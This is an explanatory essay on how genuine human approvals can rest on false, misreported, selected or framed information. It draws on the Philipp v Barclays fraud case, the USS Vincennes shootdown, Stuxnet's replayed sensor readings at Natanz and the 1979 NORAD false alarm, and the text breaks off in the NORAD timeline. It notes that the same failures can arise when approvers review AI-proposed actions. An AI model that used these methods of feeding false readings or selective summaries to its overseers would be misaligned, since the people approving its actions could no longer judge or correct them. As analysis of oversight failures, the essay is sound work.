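# Genuine human approvals given on manipulated or selected information

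## What does a genuine approval prove, and what does it leave open?

Many consequential actions can go ahead only after a particular person, the approver, consents to them. Examples include bank transfers, missile launches, changes to the settings of an industrial plant and, more recently, commands that an AI system proposes to run. An approval is genuine if the consent came from the approver, whatever he or she believed at the time. An approver can therefore give genuine approval to something they would have refused had they known the facts, even though nobody forged a signature or stole a password. The problem in such cases is in the approver's inputs, meaning everything that people or machines showed or told the approver before the decision, including summaries and recommendations.

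### A payment the customer meant to make

Bank fraud provides a well-documented example. In February 2018 a caller told Dr Robin Philipp that he worked for Britain's financial regulator and was investigating a fraud at the investment firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. Over several calls the fraudster convinced Dr Philipp and his wife, Fiona, that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Mrs Philipp then went to a Barclays branch twice and gave instructions to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to company accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Before each transfer the bank telephoned her to ask whether she had made the request and wished to proceed, and each time she confirmed it. The couple lost the £700,000, most of their life savings.

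The bank's authentication worked, since the right customer gave the instructions at the counter and confirmed them again by telephone. But she was wrong about where the money was going and why, and further questions of the same kind would probably have got the same answer. A police officer had visited the couple to warn them before either payment, and they declined to cooperate with her. After the police got the bank to freeze the account, the Philipps invented a story about an urgent contract to try to persuade its staff to release another £250,000.

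Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should have held back the payments if it had reasonable grounds for believing that someone was defrauding her. Her lawyers added that an instruction to pay criminals could not be what she "really intended". The UK Supreme Court rejected both points. Lord Leggatt reasoned that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still a real intention, even if someone else's lie produced the belief. Fraud generally gives the victim a right to undo the transaction with the fraudster, but the instruction to the bank stands. He contrasted this with a dishonest agent, such as a director who draws cheques on the company's account for himself. In that case, a bank with grounds for suspicion must make inquiries, because the customer may not have authorised the payment.

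The judgment left one point undecided. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales*, an Australian case from 1978, the judge held that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the account holders would not want it carried out if they knew what the bank knew. This comes very close to describing a genuine approval given on bad information, but it applies only when someone other than the approver already has the missing fact.

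British regulations already required banks to refund unauthorised payments, but not payments that customers had authorised themselves. The industry calls what happened to the Philipps authorised push payment (APP) fraud, "push" because the customer sends the money. Lord Leggatt thought Parliament should decide who bears such losses, and Parliament had legislated two weeks before the judgment. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the resulting rules, which have been in force since 7 October 2024. The customer's bank must reimburse a payment that the customer authorised because of a deception about who would receive the money or what it was for.

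So under these rules the payment still counts as authorised, but the loss shifts from the customer to the banks. The customer's bank must ordinarily reimburse the customer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it may refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud or if it can prove that the customer was grossly negligent. Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability exposed them to the scam. The scheme excludes international payments and payments that reach the fraudster in cryptocurrency, so it would not help Mrs Philipp today.

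A bank can allege gross negligence on the ground that the customer ignored a warning, but the Payment Systems Regulator requires that warning to be specific to the payment and to assess clearly how likely the payment is to be a scam. The bank therefore has to prove what it told the customer, which a valid authorisation does not prove. Banks seldom reject claims for gross negligence. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that, in the scheme's first year, they rejected about 3% of the 188,000 claims in scope because the customer had not taken enough care. The regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on, among other things, whether the standard of caution expected of customers needs further guidance, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

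It is harder to say how far the scheme has reduced the fraud itself. The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated it for the regulator and estimated that it cuts losses by £73 million a year. The regulator's summary, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, adds that banks now reimburse 97% of in-scope claims and 65% of all claims, and that the evaluation found no evidence of customers becoming reckless. Yet LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* notes that the banks' trade body, UK Finance, counted £576.4 million of APP losses in 2025, up 19%, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22%. The figures conflict partly because Frontier dates a fraud by the transaction and UK Finance by the closing of the claim, and because UK Finance includes payments that the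 scheme does not cover. In any case, reimbursement affects who bears the loss afterwards, and the victim still believes the story when approving the payment.

### What signatures, hashes, logs and attestation prove

When computers carry out the action, the approval is often a digital signature, which engineers tend to combine with three related tools. Each of the four proves something narrow, and none makes a record trustworthy in general, though people sometimes speak as if they did.

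A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length code that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. If a hash computed on Monday matches the hash of a file on Friday, the file is the same. The match doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true.

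To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the hash of the message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds, for practical purposes, only if the matching private key signed that exact message. NIST's *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards institute, says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so that the signatory cannot easily disown it. Strictly, the mathematics connects the message to a key, and connecting the key to a person depends on how well that person guards it. Even if the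 key is perfectly guarded, the signature doesn't show what the signer had seen or understood.

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later changes or deletions can be detected. The usual method is to chain the hashes. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code for everything before it, the log computes

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

so that altering or removing any old entry changes every code after it. This only helps if someone outside the organisation holds a recent code to compare against, since otherwise the owner can rewrite an entry and recompute the rest of the chain. With such an outside copy, the log proves that the entries up to that point are the ones that existed when the outsider received the code. It does not prove that they were true when somebody wrote them, or that somebody wrote down everything that mattered.

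Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which software it runs or which data it handled. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among three parties. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For instance, a bank's computers might refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. If the manufacturer and the chip are sound, attestation proves that a particular device reported a particular state. The approved software may still contain errors, and a device in a good state may be measuring the wrong thing.

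All four tools operate on data that already exists. A false statement hashes, signs and chains exactly as well as a true one.

### The path from event to execution

An invented case shows the stages at which an approval can go wrong. An engineer at a dam must approve any opening of the floodgates. Water rises in the reservoir (the event). A gauge measures it (the sensor). Software turns the readings into a level and a trend, and perhaps a colleague or an AI system writes a summary (processing). A screen shows the summary and the proposed gate opening (display). The engineer forms a view of what is happening (understanding), agrees to the opening (decision) and signs the order with a private key (signature). Motors then move the gate (execution).

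Five different failures can produce a genuine approval that the engineer would have withheld.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| False input | The data does not match the world | An intruder replays last month's gauge readings, so a half-empty reservoir looks full |
| Misreport | Someone misreads correct data or passes it on wrongly | The gauge shows the level falling and a colleague calls out that it is rising |
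| Display mismatch | The action on the screen differs from the action signed or carried out | The screen shows a 10% opening and the signed order opens the gate fully |
| Selection | True information appears, and other true information that would change the decision does not | The summary gives the level and the rain forecast and omits the campers downstream |
| Framing | The presentation of the same facts makes one choice more likely | The request says that opening the gate keeps nine homes in ten dry, and not that it floods one in ten |

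False input enters at or near the sensor, and the Stuxnet malware used it against the operators of an Iranian enrichment plant. Misreport happens later, between the sensor and the approver, and it contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner in 1988. After a misreport, an investigator may still be able to find the correct data somewhere in the system. With a display mismatch, unlike with the other four, the approver may understand the situation perfectly and be wrong only about the action. Selection and framing both use true statements, usually during processing or display. Adding the missing fact corrects selection but not pure framing, which omits no fact.

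Mrs Philipp's case involved false input, given to her by telephone. The bank sent the sums she asked for to the accounts she named, so there was no display mismatch.

The signature covers only the step from the order to its execution, near the end of this path. Attestation can also cover earlier steps, back through the processing software to the gauge, but not the step from the water to the gauge. None of the tools checks what the engineer understands.

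### Authorising and judging

People use approvals for two purposes, and a signature serves only the first well, which is to show who authorised the action. A bank must know whose instruction it is obeying, and the UK Supreme Court said explicitly that the wisdom of the instruction is not ordinarily the bank's concern. Even showing who authorised an action gets harder when software acts on a customer's behalf. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) summarises a consultation in which the UK Treasury asked how rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to payments by AI agents.

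The second purpose of an approval is to show that a person judged the action. Rules that require a human decision, say before a weapon fires or an automated system does something irreversible, exist mostly for this reason. Under these rules, the human is a check, which is useful only if its result depends on what is being checked.

Suppose that one request in ten is harmful, and that a well-informed approver refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. About 2.3% of the approved requests will then be harmful. If someone arranges the inputs so that harmful and harmless requests look identical, the approver will pass both kinds at the same rate. Every signature will still be valid, but 10% of the approved requests will be harmful, the same share as with no review.

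Such rules may also be meant to ensure that somebody answers for the outcome. A signature identifies that person, but deciding whether they were at fault also requires knowing what they were told. Under the British scheme, for example, a bank that blames a customer for ignoring a warning must be able to say what the warning was. A deceived approver still exercises some judgement. Mrs Philipp judged a proposal to protect her savings, which was sensible given what she believed, but it was not the proposal the bank carried out.

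An input record, a stored account of what the approver saw and heard, would let others check later what the approval rested on. Hashes, tamper-evident logs and attestation could protect this record. But it may not close the gap between authorising an action and judging it, because it can omit what persuaded the approver. Barclays could have kept a flawless record of Mrs Philipp's instructions, its two telephone calls and her answers, and that record would still have omitted the calls that persuaded her.

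## Why did the captain of USS Vincennes order fire on an airliner?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers III, approved the firing because he believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship. The ship's computers had the correct information about the airliner throughout, but the crew made errors as they read it and passed it on.

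Most public knowledge of the shootdown comes from an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Two of his superiors, General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added covering letters, called endorsements. In these they approved most of his findings and disputed some.

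### How an airliner became an F-14

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought each other, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

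On the morning of 3 July, the cruiser Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, were chasing Iranian gunboats after Vincennes's helicopter reported being fired on by one of them. The two ships opened fire at 9:43 by the ship's clock. Flight 655 took off at 9:47. The missiles hit it seven minutes later, while the gunfight was still going on. During those seven minutes, one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

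Captain Rogers was in the ship's combat information center. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and displays that could track hundreds of contacts but could not identify an aircraft's type. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each contact's position, course and label. They could not show its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console once an operator had selected the aircraft. Rogers concentrated on the boats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer beside him, to tell him about aircraft.

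The first serious mistake involved the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight. But at about 9:50, the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II code, 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

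Admiral Fogarty could explain the Mode II report fairly well. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area his device was querying stayed over the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The signal was probably real, but the sailor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The ship's main computers never connected a Mode II code with Flight 655.

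Within about a minute another operator had labeled the contact "F-14" on the large screen. The crew had some chances to correct the label. The identification supervisor had checked the airline schedule when the contact first appeared, but Flight 655 was due out at 9:50 Iranian time, which was 9:20 on the ship's clock, and it left 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, blames the supervisor's failure to identify the flight on the delay, the time zones and the darkness of the room. At about 9:51 an officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

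The ship also broadcast repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. The silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. Admiral Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with his climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he was, he might not have known that the warnings were for him, since they did not quote his transponder code and some of those on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy later told the international civil aviation body that only one warning was too clear for him to mistake it for a warning to another aircraft. USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

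### What the captain heard and what the ship recorded

At 9:51 Captain Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, unless it turned away. When it reached 20 miles, he waited, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had not detected the radar emissions he would have expected from a fighter. Admiral Fogarty concluded that the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before the order to fire. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the others informed about the aircraft, began reporting that it was descending. The investigators estimated that the captain made his decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

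The ship's data tapes show a continuous climb. The right-hand column below gives altitudes that crew members recalled when the investigators questioned them.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude that crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 (the coordinator); 7,700 (an air controller) |
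| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 (the coordinator); 7,800 (a tracking operator) |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 (two operators) |

Some of these memories are probably of the aircraft falling after it was hit. Admiral Fogarty found that it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. He concluded that one crew member who gave that figure was remembering the fall, and the same may be true of others. The tracking operator told the inquiry about his 7,800-foot figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." But false memories can't be the full explanation, because the adviser told the captain before the launch that the aircraft was descending.

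The adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the altitude increasing, but he did not check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers had the highest confidence in the adviser, and usually left the readouts to operators who were better trained to read them. So the adviser accepted the coordinator's error, and Rogers accepted it from the adviser as fact.

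### Where the descent came from

Admiral Fogarty could not reconcile the descent reports with the data. He suggested that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have misread his readout and swapped the two numbers. The range was falling by about a mile every ten seconds, so either mistake would have sounded like a dive. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress who is already convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief.

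A different explanation, now widely repeated, is that Captain Rogers was given information about the wrong aircraft because a track number had been reused. American and allied ships shared their radar pictures over a data link, which identified each contact by a four-digit track number. Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while Sides had picked up the same aircraft and reported it as 4131. The Aegis computers merged the two tracks and kept 4131, without alerting anyone. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed this track into the link that Vincennes was using. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and read out the course of the A-6, so the captain heard that the contact was descending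 at about 450 knots.

This account seems to have originated with Captain Rogers and is not in the 1988 report. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, attributes it to a talk Rogers gave to students there on 9 August 1990 and to later interviews with him. He may have told it to others earlier. By 2018, Cox was presenting it as settled fact in the Navy's own history.

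One entry in the 1988 timeline supports this explanation. At 9:52 a console operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Flight 655 was then between 20 and 25 miles away, so somebody called up the wrong aircraft at about the time Captain Rogers says he asked his question. Admiral Fogarty ruled out a data link mix-up in which a second aircraft shared the number 4131, but that finding does not cover the reuse of the abandoned number 4474.

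However, the entry doesn't show what the operator said, or whether he said anything. The timing is also a problem, because Captain Rogers places his question when the airliner was 20 miles away, while Admiral Fogarty places the first wrong reports about 45 seconds later, after it had come within 15 miles. The coordinator also recalled reporting a range and altitude at every mile from 11 miles inward. Those ranges fit the airliner and can't have come from an aircraft more than 100 miles away.

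Dotterway tested the account by plotting 18 recollections from 12 crew members against the recorded data. Some matched the airliner's climb and others matched a descending path, so she concluded that the crew had been watching two aircraft without realising it. But the same split would appear if some witnesses misremembered the airliner's fall as happening before the missile launch. Captain Rogers also had an interest in an explanation in which his crew had read their instruments correctly, though he told her that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle. The reused number may well have produced an early false report and made later ones easier to believe, but it doesn't explain the coordinator's repeated reports. Under both explanations, the failure was a misreport.

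### Two officers who might have changed the outcome

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, commander of the American task force, was in Bahrain aboard another ship. He was also an approver, and consented to two actions that morning, the first of which was firing on the gunboats. At 9:39 his headquarters asked Vincennes to verify that the boats were not leaving. The cruiser replied that they were closing in, and received permission to fire at 9:41. According to Cox, Less did not know that Vincennes had by then entered Iranian territorial waters. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that the cruiser's computers recorded the boats turning towards it only at 9:42, a time that Admiral Crowe made public in testimony to Congress in 1992. If Crowe remembered the time correctly, the cruiser's reply was wrong when it was sent.

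The second was the plan to shoot down the aircraft. Vincennes reported an approaching Iranian F-14, and Admiral Less agreed to the plan but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and no time to verify the report otherwise, so all his information about the aircraft came from the ship requesting his approval.

Commander David Carlson of USS Sides was in a better position, because his ship did have the link and was tracking the same aircraft on its own radar. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but in Carlson's own account, reported by the U.S. Naval Institute, he judged only that it was no threat, because it was slow and climbing, it gave off no radar emissions, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Two of his crew had recognised it as a pilgrim flight. One recalled telling the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did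 not remember hearing it.

Commander Carlson, aboard Sides, was astonished to hear that Vincennes intended to fire, and rechecked his reasoning for a mistake. The cruiser had a far better radar and an intelligence team aboard. "He must know something I don't know," he thought of Captain Rogers, and did not call him. In fact, the data from the cruiser's equipment supported Carlson's assessment. He later accepted some of the responsibility for not having pushed for a second look. Still, it was easier to stay calm aboard Sides, which was not in a gunfight and did not have the aircraft coming straight at it.

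### Did the altitude error matter, and who was to blame?

Admiral Fogarty found that Captain Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended that the Navy discipline no one. In his endorsement, Admiral Crowe argued that the wrong altitude report probably did not decide the matter. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He noted that it had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer, and that there was almost no time left. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Crowe also argued at his press briefing that Rogers already had permission to fire when the first descent report came.

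General Crist disagreed about the altitude. He approved of the captain's decision given what the captain had heard, but thought the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". He sent the adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Admiral Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

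General Crist's argument seems stronger, although nobody can settle the question. Captain Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and did not use it, which suggests that he was still weighing the evidence when the descent reports arrived. Admiral Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and wrote that the captain "might not have engaged" had he relied only on the ship's computers. But the aircraft was about to come too close for his missiles, so Rogers would have had to decide within seconds even without the descent reports. He also testified that the descent was one piece of information among many.

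Other critics focused more on the hour before the last minute than on the last minute itself. Commander Carlson published his criticism in the Naval Institute's magazine in September 1989. He said the cruiser's aggressive behaviour had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He also thought the gunboats might have felt threatened and fired only warning shots, Stars and Stripes (1989) reports. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the helicopter had orders to stay at least four miles from the boats, but its pilot admitted under oath that he had gone within two or three. The Institute says Captain Rogers then headed north at high speed although the helicopter was already safe, and later gave different reasons for doing so. One was that he wanted the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles,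 although it was already within their range. Another was that he feared losing radio contact with it.

The two sides disagree mainly about the gunfight. Admiral Crowe listed it first among the problems that the captain "could not control or discount". The critics say the captain largely caused it, along with the noise, distraction and shortage of time that made the misreport so hard to catch. If they are right, Captain Rogers could have acted reasonably in the last four minutes and still bear much of the blame. Admiral Crowe held Iran principally responsible, for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it.

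### What the tapes corrected

Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made much the same errors in his first public statements on the shootdown as the captain had made. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares those statements with Admiral Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, and that electronic signals marked it as an F-14. His figures match the report that Vincennes sent that day, which gave 7,800 feet and descending, a speed of 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour) and the Mode II code. The same misreport had passed from the coordinator to the captain and then to Crowe, who repeated it to the public.

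The data tapes left the ship on 5 July, and Navy analysts in Virginia sent their first results on 8 and 9 July. They found that the aircraft was climbing steadily at about 380 knots, transmitting only the civilian code, and flying inside the corridor, a little over three miles from its centre. Before the report came out in August, the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* carried a leak that both nearby frigates had seen the airliner climbing or flying level. The leak was right about only one of them, since Admiral Fogarty found that the other, Elmer Montgomery, never had the aircraft on radar.

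The tapes recorded each contact's position, speed, altitude and transponder code, the messages on the data link, and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. But the investigators could not extract data from the display system used by the captain, his adviser and the officer directing the ship's weapons, so they could not tell what those three had called up on their consoles. They had to rely on testimony for what people said over the internal voice circuits. The adviser recalled continuous reports of falling altitude, while an operator on another circuit did not remember hearing any. The tapes therefore showed what information reached the ship more fully than what reached the captain, and they could not show what he believed.

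They also corrected only what officials chose to publish. Admiral Crowe had told reporters that Vincennes was in international waters, and the public version of the investigation did not mention that the ship had crossed into Iranian waters. Cox notes that Crowe later admitted the error.

Admiral Fogarty recommended changes at the points where correct data had been lost or misdirected. He wanted the large screens to be able to show altitude and the transponder query to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Admiral Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending", and that designers separate the crucial information from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. None of the recommendations dealt with reused track numbers. Altitude on the large screen would have let Captain Rogers see for himself that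 the aircraft was climbing, if he had looked away from the boats.

Nobody in this case was trying to deceive the captain. The coordinator was shouting by the end because he sincerely thought the aircraft was about to attack and feared that the officers had forgotten it. This limits the comparison with manipulation. Because the errors on Vincennes were accidental, contrary evidence remained available on the adviser's readout, aboard Sides and in the warning from the officer who jumped up. Someone who wanted Captain Rogers to fire would have had good reason to tamper with that evidence too.

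## What happens when the instruments are fed false data?

Stuxnet was malicious software that pushed machinery at an Iranian uranium plant beyond its limits. Its creators made the control room's instruments keep showing normal values so that the operators would see nothing wrong. The operators could read the instruments correctly and still be wrong about the condition of the machines.

Anti-virus researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The fullest analysis comes from Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who reverse-engineered the code. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two separate attacks within Stuxnet, which hid their effects in different ways. Langner also notes that American officials later described the operation to a New York Times reporter.

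### A plant that expected breakages

The target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on a European design from around 1970 and broke often. But Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so its engineers designed the plant to keep running despite the failures. They connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and divided each cascade into 15 stages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it and the rest kept running. Its green dot on the control-room screen then turned grey. Official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 show grey dots on the screen, so officials apparently didn't mind making the failures public.

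Closing off several centrifuges in one stage raises the gas pressure in the others. The centrifuges run at close to a vacuum, and extra gas strains their spinning rotors. At about 100 millibars, a tenth of normal air pressure, the gas turns solid at room temperature. Each stage therefore had a pressure sensor and an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a limit.

Small industrial computers, called controllers, read the sensors and moved the valves. A controller has no screen or keyboard, so operators monitor the process on ordinary computers that get their data from the controller. Anyone who took over a controller could determine both what the valves did and what the operators saw.

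### The pressure attack

An unidentified person submitted the earlier version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, and no anti-virus company understood what it was. It infected the controllers of the protection system, each of which could serve six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The code sat between the controller's normal program and the signals going to and from the equipment. Most of the time it passed these signals on unchanged. When the plant reached a particular combination of conditions, the attack began:

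1. The code recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds.
2. It played the recording in a loop to the normal program, and through it to the operators' screens and the alarm software.
3. It closed the valves around every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, so that gas kept entering the cascade and could not leave.
4. It closed off more centrifuges elsewhere, except in the stage where the gas came in, which raised the pressure further in those still running.
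5. It kept the exhaust valves shut.

The last step was the hardest, because a separate small device in each stage controlled when the exhaust valve opened. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors. Calibration determines which pressure each electrical signal represents, and the altered version converted every signal to a normal pressure. Other sensors where gas entered and left the cascade would have shown abnormal pressures and set off an alarm, but they were the same product with the same logic, so the same change worked on them.

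The controller's normal program kept running throughout, but it received healthy readings and its commands had no effect. Meanwhile the malicious code monitored the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped the attack before they failed in large numbers. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors so they would break early, perhaps weeks after the attack. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have been simpler, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

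### The rotor-speed attack

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version infected different controllers, which set the speed of the rotors, and it acted about once a month. In one attack it raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. In the next it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes in all. A rotor shakes violently at certain speeds in between, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

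The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, which keeps the rotor speed in the controller's memory up to date. Monitoring software reads the speed from that memory, which still held the value from just before the attack. A healthy rotor turns at a constant speed, so the frozen number looked right. It is not certain that anyone at Natanz was watching the number, because the monitoring software does not appear in any footage of the control rooms. Only the pressure attack replayed a 21-second recording of readings. Many accounts say the speed attack did too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

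Stuxnet also hid its own code. A February 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec found that people who checked a controller for unauthorised changes would not see any. An engineer who distrusted the readings and inspected the program behind them would have seen false data there too.

The speed attack left evidence outside the readings. Staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a standstill and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. If the plant used the monitoring software, infected computers were also sending the controllers odd messages every five seconds, which Langner's team spotted within hours in its laboratory. The attackers also left the protection system alone this time, so operators could still see broken centrifuges as grey dots, but the damage looked like what they were used to.

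### What did the operators approve?

There is no record of anyone at Natanz signing a consent to the higher pressures or speeds, and nobody asked for one. The operators only let the plant keep running. In much human supervision, a process likewise continues until a person stops it, and others later treat the lack of an objection as consent. But that person has to notice something wrong before deciding whether to step in. The false readings gave the operators no reason to intervene, so even a careful operator would have let the plant run.

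An operator who grew suspicious during the pressure attack might not have been able to do much. The normal program's commands had no effect, so a command sent through the same controller to open a valve would presumably have failed too. The engineers would have had to stop the gas in some way that bypassed the controller.

It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. Nobody has published the number of controllers it infected, and Langner concedes that the problems international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. He still estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years, which is best taken as an informed guess. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced even a total loss. Some of this uncertainty arises because the attack imitated ordinary wear, so the damage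 it caused looked like normal breakdowns.

A log of the plant's readings would probably not have shown whether they were true. Suppose Natanz had recorded the controller's pressure reading every second in a tamper-evident log and kept a copy of the latest hash abroad. In one hour of the pressure attack, the log would have stored the same 21 seconds of readings about 171 times, and every hash would have been correct. The log would have proved that the controller reported normal pressure at those times, and an inspector could easily have concluded that the pressure was normal.

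A careful inspector might have noticed the repetition, since real readings fluctuate and never repeat exactly for an hour. But an attacker could hide the repetition by adding a little random noise to the recording. The speed attack would have been even harder to detect from a log, which would have shown the same number before, during and after it. To expose either attack, the plant needed evidence that did not pass through the infected controller, such as a microphone in the hall or readings that each sensor signed itself.

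### A missile attack that only one system could see

American missile-warning staff had evidence of this kind when false data reached them on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for attacks from its base inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile launch. The data came from a test. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff had planned to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system to try out new software.

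The test data somehow crossed from the software under test to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls a distortion. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the data was designed to look like a Soviet attack, and in that respect it was as dangerous as a deliberate forgery.

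The most detailed official account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The table combines it with two shorter sources: the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to the American mission at NATO, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

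| Time after the first alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
| At once | The test attack appears on live displays. NORAD's staff cannot tell that it is false and begin the procedures for a mass raid |
| Within 1 minute | Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, notice details that do not fit a real attack. NORAD's staff begin to notice them at about the same time |
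| 3 minutes | The test data stops reaching the live system |
| Under 6 minutes | The command posts, linked in an emergency conference, judge the attack to be false |
| 8 minutes | NORAD formally assesses that no attack is under way |

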